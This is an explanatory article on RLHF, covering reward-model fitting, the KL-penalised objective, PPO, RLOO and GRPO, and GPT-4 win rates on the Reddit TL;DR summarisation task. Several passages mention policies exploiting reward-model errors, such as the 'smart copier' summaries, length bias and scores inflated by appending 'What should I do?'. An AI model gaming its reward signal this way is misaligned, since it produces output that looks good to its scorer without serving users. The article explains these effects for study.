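# Reward models, online reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 win rate as a measure of the result

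## What is being trained and what is being measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Before this, developers train the model on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. A good prediction of what someone would write next can still be a poor answer to a question, because the writing includes careless and mistaken text. RLHF adds information from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to those choices. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards the ones that receive a high reward. Here, the actions are the model's own freshly written answers and the reward is the score. Swamy, Choudhury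 and colleagues (2025) observed in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the developers of the most capable models almost always used this procedure, although simpler ones existed.

Measuring whether the training worked is a separate problem. No formula measures the quality of a piece of writing, so researchers compare the trained model's answers with a fixed set of other answers and count how often the trained model's answer is judged better. At first, people judged the answers. From 2023, researchers commonly used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as the judge and reported the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

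### The TL;DR task

Much of the research uses one small task, summarizing Reddit posts. People who write a long post on Reddit, a forum site, often add a summary of a sentence or two under the heading "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with about 3 million such posts. They filtered these for quality and kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which left 123,169. They held back about 5 per cent of these for validation. The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, is the post with its title and forum name, followed by "TL;DR:". The answer is the summary the model writes next.

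In one of the posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the woman at a festival, they will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and excited. His own summary mentions the beach and his terror and asks what to bring and do. A model trained only to imitate such summaries wrote that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier, and included the same questions. The model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with RLHF kept more of the post: the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves.

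Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their open reproduction of the work, that the task suits experiments because the summaries are short and their faults are fairly easy to spot. Research on summarising more often uses news articles, but a program could do well on those by copying, because labelers (the people whom researchers pay to compare summaries) preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary that came with it. Copying does badly on the Reddit posts in TL;DR, but their range of subjects is narrow, with about two thirds concerning relationships.

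Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train the language model on prompts paired with answers that people wrote, in this case posts with their authors' summaries. The resulting model writes plausible summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that this method trains the model to imitate every human summary, including the bad ones, and does not distinguish between an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym. Preference pairs can supply that distinction. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that records which one a person preferred. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons of TL;DR summaries; the training portion of the public dataset that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858.

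### The procedure in outline

Stage one produces the reward model. Developers usually take the supervised fine-tuned model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They feed in a post with each of its two summaries and adjust the network so that the preferred summary gets the higher number. The reward model can then score any summary of any post, including summaries that nobody has read.

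Stage two trains the policy, the standard name for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy begins as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, and a second copy, the reference policy, stays frozen. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The training program also subtracts a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from the reference policy. The cycle then repeats with new summaries from the changed policy. The main runs of Stiennon and colleagues went through a million summaries, none of which needed a human label.

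To evaluate the finished policy, researchers have it summarise posts that were not used in its training. Each summary is compared with a baseline, a fixed answer to the same prompt, which for TL;DR is usually the summary written by the post's author. A human labeler, or a language model acting as a judge, picks the better of the two. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties usually counting as half, so 50 per cent means that the policy writes about as well as the baseline. Using human labelers, Stiennon and colleagues found that their RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) won 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries, and a statistical correction for length lowered their results by about five points.

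### From choices to scores

People often disagree about which summary is better. According to an appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers who saw the same pair in the training data chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

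P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores 0.5 more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 0.62, so people should choose A in 62 cases out of 100. The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, because adding ten points to every score would leave the differences unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the level by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

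*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one defeats the other. Under the plain formula, the chance that a person chooses the lower-scoring option approaches zero as the gap grows, but people click the wrong button at much the same rate however obvious the choice. The paper therefore assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

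A harder case comes from a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers both the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, but describes her as unsure whether to try dresses on, which she never quite says. The other has no errors but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. If the vote share is treated as the probability of preferring the first summary, the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of about 0.29 in score. The gap would be the same whether all seven labelers were close to undecided, or four always put coverage first and three always put accuracy first. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry assumption is unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis, as most of the field does.

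### Distance from the reference policy

The penalty in stage two needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. That measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take an answer that the policy has just written, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the policy's answers:

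KL(policy, reference) = E[log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x))]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and E denotes the average over such answers. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical. The order of the two policies also matters, because the average is over the trained policy's own answers. An answer that this policy has stopped giving adds almost nothing, while one that it gives but the reference policy hardly ever would adds a great deal.

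Real values are larger because the logarithms add up over a summary's many tokens. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ended at a divergence of 14, so its summaries were, on a geometric average, about a million times more probable under the policy than under the supervised model it came from. Spread over 48 tokens, a divergence of 14 is about 0.3 per token, which makes each token roughly a third more likely.

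### Online and offline training

Stage two is a form of online training. The current policy generates the answers, and the reward model scores them as training goes on. Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs and samples no new answers. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolate the difference by using the same prompts and training objective in both cases and changing only the source of the answers. Online training in this sense requires no extra human labels, because the model that scores the new answers was fitted to the original pairs.

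The word "online" has an older sense that causes confusion. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues called their data collection online because they kept gathering human labels on the policy's latest answers and refitted the reward model as they went. Stiennon and colleagues called their own setting offline because they gathered labels in large batches, but their policy learned from its own fresh summaries throughout, so it counts as online by the definition of Tang and colleagues. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) still uses the older sense, defining online RLHF by new preference feedback in every round.

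### Reward model and judge

Reward models and judges are easy to confuse because both evaluate answers. A reward model gives one answer at a time a numerical score. Developers fit it to preference pairs for the task and use it during training. A judge is usually a general-purpose model that has not been fitted to those pairs. It takes written instructions, the prompt and two answers, and outputs either which answer is better or a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this pairwise comparison. It also describes a version in which the judge grades a single answer, which is more like what a reward model does.

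Separating training from evaluation matters more than the format. Stage two trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. A high final score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, not whether the summaries improved. Evaluating the summaries requires a judgement from a source other than the reward model.

### From video clips to model judges

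The method began with Atari games and simulated robots, not language. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing a game or moving a robot, and fitted a reward model to their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviour such as a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

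Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, with mixed success. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue stories in a given style. For summaries they used 60,000, and the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labelers liked the results, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by using larger models and supervising the labelers much more closely. People preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the same steps to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and trained the models known as InstructGPT. Labelers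 preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

All of these projects relied on people for the final comparison because the automatic alternative was weak. ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It gives no credit for paraphrases, and shuffling a summary's sentences changes the score little. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers on the better summary in about 57 per cent of pairs from their supervised models, but in only about 50 per cent of pairs from their RLHF model, which is no better than chance. On the RLHF pairs, labelers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model agreed with them 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE therefore became less useful as the summaries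 improved. Open-ended questions pose a more basic problem, because there may be no reference answer to compare against.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. The training labels for the TL;DR work took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers also had to write instructions, train the labelers and check their agreement. Human evaluation needs fresh comparisons for every new model, so testing many versions of a policy soon becomes impractical. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models as substitutes for human judges. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and suggested that this was because such models had often been trained with RLHF themselves. In the same year Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compute win rates against the human-written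 summaries on TL;DR, and ran a smaller study with human raters to check GPT-4's judgments.

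## Stage one: fitting the reward model

### Collecting the comparisons

The first decision is which prompts to use. For TL;DR, they come from Reddit. A general assistant has no such ready supply, so Ouyang and colleagues had to create one for InstructGPT. OpenAI's customers seldom gave the older GPT-3 models plain instructions, so labelers wrote the first prompts. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on the uses people had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT model was running on OpenAI's public test page, the researchers used the prompts customers typed there. They took no more than 200 from any customer and put all of a customer's prompts on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a good test result could not come from having trained on the same person's requests. The reward model's training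 set had 33,000 prompts. Almost half asked for a new piece of writing, and about 4 per cent asked for a summary.

Each prompt then needs at least two answers. In the TL;DR work, these came from the current policy, the supervised model, the original posters and a few simple baselines. For InstructGPT, most came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO. The TL;DR labelers compared two summaries at a time, whereas Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

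These pairs take little effort to collect, but they overlap, since every answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It fitted quirks of the training examples and did worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together in one batch element. The network then processes each of the nine answers once, and a single update uses all 36 pairs. This saved computing time and made the reward model more accurate on new comparisons.

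The researchers chose the InstructGPT labelers with a screening test that partly measured how well they spotted harmful answers. These labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who were hired without the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so poor recruitment does not explain the disagreement. The researchers also told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the policy in the final evaluation.

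Labels can come from people, from a language model that chooses between the answers, or from a program that checks them against a known solution, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*. Model labels are much cheaper than human ones, but the reward model learns the labelling model's mistakes and biases, which can inflate the policy's score if the labelling model later judges the policy.

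### The scoring head and the loss

The scoring head is a new layer that replaces the next-token output. It has a single set of weights, which combines the numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer into one score. These weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with what it has already learned. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their policy with 175 billion, because it needed far less computing and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

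Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the choice that the labeler actually made is sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The strength of each correction is one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice, which is 0.31 in the first case. A gap of 4 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.98 and hardly changes the network, while the same gap in the wrong direction produces a correction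 at almost full strength. If labelers split 69 to 31 on a pair, the opposing corrections balance at a gap of 0.8.

Only the gap between the two scores enters the loss, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. The constant added to both scores could even differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers never compare answers to different prompts. Stage two uses the score of one answer at a time, so developers have to choose an overall level for the scores. Ouyang and colleagues did this the same way as the TL;DR work. They set the average score of human-written answers to zero, so a positive score meant better than a typical human answer. Shifting every score by one constant does not remove differences between prompts.

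A reward model's accuracy rises slowly with more data and a larger network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. Developers usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. That limit looks too strict, since eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained were trained for two passes.

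### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of comparisons not used in training in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the new group, compared with 72.4 per cent on the labelers who supplied the training data. Most of what the reward models learned therefore carried over to new labelers, at least those from the same hiring pool.

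Both figures are close to the 72.6 per cent at which labelers agreed with each other, but a reward model can agree with labelers more often than that. If 83 per cent of people would choose the same answer on every pair, two random labelers would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72 per cent of the time, while a reward model that always scored the majority's answer higher would match a random labeler 83 per cent of the time. The TL;DR labels are consistent with this, since taking the most common choice of three labelers, instead of one labeler's choice, raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

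An average can also hide a specific weakness, so Stiennon and colleagues tested for particular faults. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8 per cent of cases, and a separate group of people chose it in 84.1 per cent. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2 per cent of the time. It did much worse on edits that improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the edited version higher in 62.6 per cent of cases, while people preferred it in 76.4 per cent. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, a smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score if someone had added "What should I do?" to the end.

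A best-of-n test comes closer to actual use and requires no policy training. Researchers sample n answers from a policy, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and check whether the answers they keep are better than ordinary ones. Malik and colleagues ran this test on 113 reward models. They used one language model to generate 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations, including mathematics, programming and factual questions, and recorded the quality of the answers each reward model scored highest.

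### What benchmark scores predict

Developers who download a reward model instead of fitting their own usually start from a public benchmark. RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four areas: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, and by 2025 several reward models scored above 90. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six areas the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the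 gap between the scores for "red" and "green" is no larger than the gap between either of them and a wrong answer.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but they predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models that matched the policy's base model and training prompts all produced policies at about the DPO level, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies because they had been built from a different base model or fitted to different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply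 a top reward model's recipe to their own base model.

Other studies found similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench score and the quality of the trained policy among the strongest reward models of 2024. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training. One weakness is that their main experiments used another reward model's score as the "true" quality, but they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies.

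One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound grows as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

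Razin and colleagues also took an existing reward model as the truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but a policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked the policy's answers correctly only 59 to 66 per cent of the time. The less accurate reward models had this advantage only in short training runs. With longer training, the true quality they produced levelled off sooner and could fall. The best reward model also differed from one starting policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

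Shang and colleagues add that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is below the policy's average, because training then will not make the answer more common. When they stopped counting errors of the second type, the accuracy measure usually predicted the results better, though still weakly.

Part of the trouble is measuring the policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained the same starting policy with each of several reward models and tested the results on sets of open-ended questions. Of the five existing reward models compared, InternLM2-Reward-20B gave the best result on AlpacaEval and the worst on Arena-Hard, where the policy scored lower than before training. Benchmarks for reward models can also rank them differently. In *Think Twice* (2025), one reward model beat another by 93.8 to 87.6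 on RewardBench but lost by 60.2 to 67.1 on RMB, a similar benchmark.

A benchmark is thus useful for rejecting bad reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires a trial run with the actual policy and prompts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such runs are expensive and that their results depend on many settings of the training algorithm. If people judge the results, any flaw in human approval that distorted the reward model can also distort the evaluation.

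### Correcting for length

The weakness on shortened summaries is an example of length bias, in which a reward model scores long answers higher than their content justifies. Labelers often do prefer a longer answer because it contains more, and length is easy for a network to learn. The effect can depend on the reward model's size. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), answers grew longer in training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model but stayed much steadier in length with a 72-billion-parameter one.

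Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores after the reward model has produced them, with no new labels and no retraining. They treat each score as a sum of two parts:

score(answer) = quality(answer) + bias(length of answer)

Averaging the scores of many answers of about the same length gives an estimate of the bias at that length. Suppose answers of around 2,000 characters average 1.5 and answers of around 1,000 characters average 0.9. The estimated advantage of the longer length is then 0.6. If a long answer outscores a short one by only 0.4, subtracting this difference puts the short answer ahead by 0.2. A smoother version replaces the plain average with a regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length.

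Across 33 reward models, calibration by regression raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and correcting 300,000 scores took about 30 seconds on one processor. The researchers also used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, and trained policies on those pairs with DPO. For one version of Llama 3 8B, the win rate, statistically adjusted for length, rose from 41.8 per cent with the raw scores to 51.4 per cent with the corrected ones, and the average answer shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. These policies were trained offline, and online training might respond differently.

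The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. In TL;DR, a longer summary often covers more of the post, so subtracting the whole length effect would remove some real merit along with the bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues offer an adjustable setting that subtracts only part of that effect.

### When one score per answer is not enough

A calibrated reward model still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. As the wedding-dress post showed, you can't tell from a score gap whether raters want different things or are all nearly undecided. If 60 people out of 100 like detailed answers and 40 like short ones, a reward model can predict the split exactly and look fine on held-out pairs, but in stage two a policy that maximises the score will move towards giving everyone detailed answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as compressing differing preferences into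 a single number. Benchmarks for individual taste are also still weak guides. The one in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted the ranking of PPO-trained policies with a correlation of 0.37, and the two older benchmarks it was compared with did worse.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle even if every labeler is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for each of these preferences, when the true figure is 67 per cent.

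A pairwise preference model avoids the problem. It takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better, so it can give 67 per cent for all three pairs. However, stage two requires a reward for each answer. Developers can use an answer's average chance of beating other answers to the same prompt, but eight answers then require 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. When preferences form a circle, there is also no best answer to train towards. The closest substitute is a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each, since no single answer beats that policy more than half the time.

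### Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is an ordinary language model, with no scoring head, that writes an assessment of the answer before giving a verdict. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), reward models that give a single score do best on the standard benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. Generative ones are easier to inspect but vary more from one run to the next. Their written reasons may also be unreliable, since generative reward models often invent criticisms to justify a biased verdict, according to *RubricBench* (2026).

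A rubric is meant to limit this by splitting quality into separate checks. For the Reddit post about a first date, the checks might be whether the summary mentions that it is a first date, whether it mentions the cycling, whether it includes the request for tips, and whether it adds anything that is not in the post. A program then combines the results into a reward.

Using rubrics changes most of stage one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models apply the rubric to each sampled answer and keeps the median mark for every criterion. It then trains a smaller generative model by reinforcement learning to reproduce those marks, with a further reward for output in the correct format. It does not train the smaller model's written reasoning directly. Other designs keep more of the old procedure. *Support Vector Rubrics* still uses preference pairs, but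 to learn the weight of each criterion. *Open Rubric System* leaves the language model unmodified, has it compare two answers on one criterion at a time, and combines the results outside the model.

In mid-2025, the best score on RewardBench 2 was 84.1, from a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a generative reward model, scored 79.5. Gemini did much better in mathematics (89.8 to 77.6) but much worse at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones (80.5 to 98.4). Better rubrics alone will not close such gaps, because some errors do not come from the rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) had to add a category for these errors when it sorted the failures of rubric-based judging on this benchmark.

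Generative reward models are also hard to choose by benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two generative reward models that had similar benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following, the other's average score on those tests collapsed.

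## Stage two: training the policy on its own answers

### The objective and its exact solution

Training in stage two balances the reward model's score against distance from the reference policy. The usual objective is:

objective = E[r(y)] − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, E is the average over the policy's own answers, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty is meant to discourage the policy from giving only one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) add in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that keeping the divergence small largely preserves what the reference policy could already do.

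For any one prompt, a formula gives the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In this formula, π* is the best policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
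| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each product by their total, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the exponentials, which raises C's probability to 80 per cent.

The average reward is 0.70 under the reference policy and 1.35 under the best policy for β = 1. A policy that always answered C would have an average reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference policy would be log 5, or 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39. That is lower than the objective for the untrained reference policy, 0.70, and for the best policy, 1.03.

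*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the formula is right. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(policy, π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can change only the second term, which is zero only when the policy equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update in which the reference policy is the prior, the reward is evidence about which answers are good, and π* is the posterior.

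Under this formula, adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the best policy, because Z absorbs the constant, so the arbitrary score levels from stage one have no effect on it. An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

### One step of PPO

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for real summaries. Training programs instead use samples to approach the best policy. PPO does this with four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that the weights of four 7-billion-parameter networks take up about 56 gigabytes, not counting the working memory that training needs.

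At the start of each training step, the policy samples a summary for each post in a batch. The reward model gives each finished summary one score, which the program assigns to the summary's last token. The program also computes a KL penalty for every token, equal to the token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues give a small example in their earlier reproduction of the code that Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019. The prompt is "usually", and GPT-2 continues with a comma, "he" and "would". After one update, the log-probabilities of these three tokens differ from the reference policy's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, so the comma has become 28 per cent less likely and "would" 89 per cent more likely. With β = 0.15, the starting value in that code, the penalty adds 0.05 to the comma's reward and 0.01 to the reward for "he",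 and takes 0.10 from the reward for "would". If the reward model scores the whole phrase at 0.4, that score is added to the last token's reward, and the three rewards are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The penalty can raise the reward for a single token, but over many samples it lowers the reward on average.

The score arrives only at the end, so the program has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. It does this by estimating each token's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than the value model had predicted. Suppose the value model predicted 0.20 before the comma, 0.25 before "he" and 0.10 before "would". The error at each token is its reward plus the next prediction minus the current one:

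- comma: 0.05 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.10
- "he": 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.14
- "would": 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

A token's advantage is its own error plus the errors of later tokens, each multiplied by λ once for every token of distance. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. The word "he" has a slightly positive advantage, although the predicted reward fell after it, because later gains outweigh that drop.

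The update then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Sampling is slow, so PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch. After the first change to the policy, however, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of it. The program therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises:

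min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, a positive advantage creates an incentive to raise that probability only up to 0.12, and a negative advantage creates an incentive to lower it only down to 0.08.

Clipping limits how far the policy can move on a single batch, and the limit resets with the next batch. The KL penalty also restrains the policy, but it applies to the total distance from the frozen reference policy.

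To finish the step, the program adjusts the value model's predictions towards the rewards that followed, discards the answers and samples new ones. With 512 summaries in a batch, a run of a million summaries takes about 2,000 steps.

### Methods that drop parts of PPO

PPO was developed in fields such as robotics and games, where a policy starts out random and one large update in the wrong direction can ruin it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that a fine-tuned language model is much safer to update, because it already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Of the λ values they tried, λ = 1 gave the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. At λ = 1, the advantage is the total reward that followed minus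 the value model's prediction. Lower values rely more on the value model's later predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can train the policy by treating the whole answer as one action. It subtracts a comparison level from the answer's reward and adjusts the answer's probability in proportion to the difference, called the advantage. In RLOO, the leave-one-out version, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the comparison level for each answer is the average reward of the others. Suppose four summaries of a post earn 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best summary has an advantage of 4, because the other three average 2. The advantages of the rest are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. The other answers replace the value model, so training needs one fewer network. RLOO also drops clipping and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

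On TL;DR, with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four answers per prompt won 77.9 per cent of comparisons against the reference summaries, while PPO won 67.6 per cent. On a dialogue dataset the gap was as large as 32 points, but PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. That PPO run may have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence against PPO in general. Ahmadian and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's judgements with people's, and they did not study over-optimisation. Lambert notes that PPO can assign credit to each token separately and reuse a batch for several updates, which matters when sampling uses most of the compute.

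Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of answers and drops the value model, but keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 would give nearly identical advantages, so tiny differences in score, which may only be noise, affect the update as strongly as large ones.

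GRPO also makes the KL penalty a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these methods are closely related and that a developer could combine RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipping.

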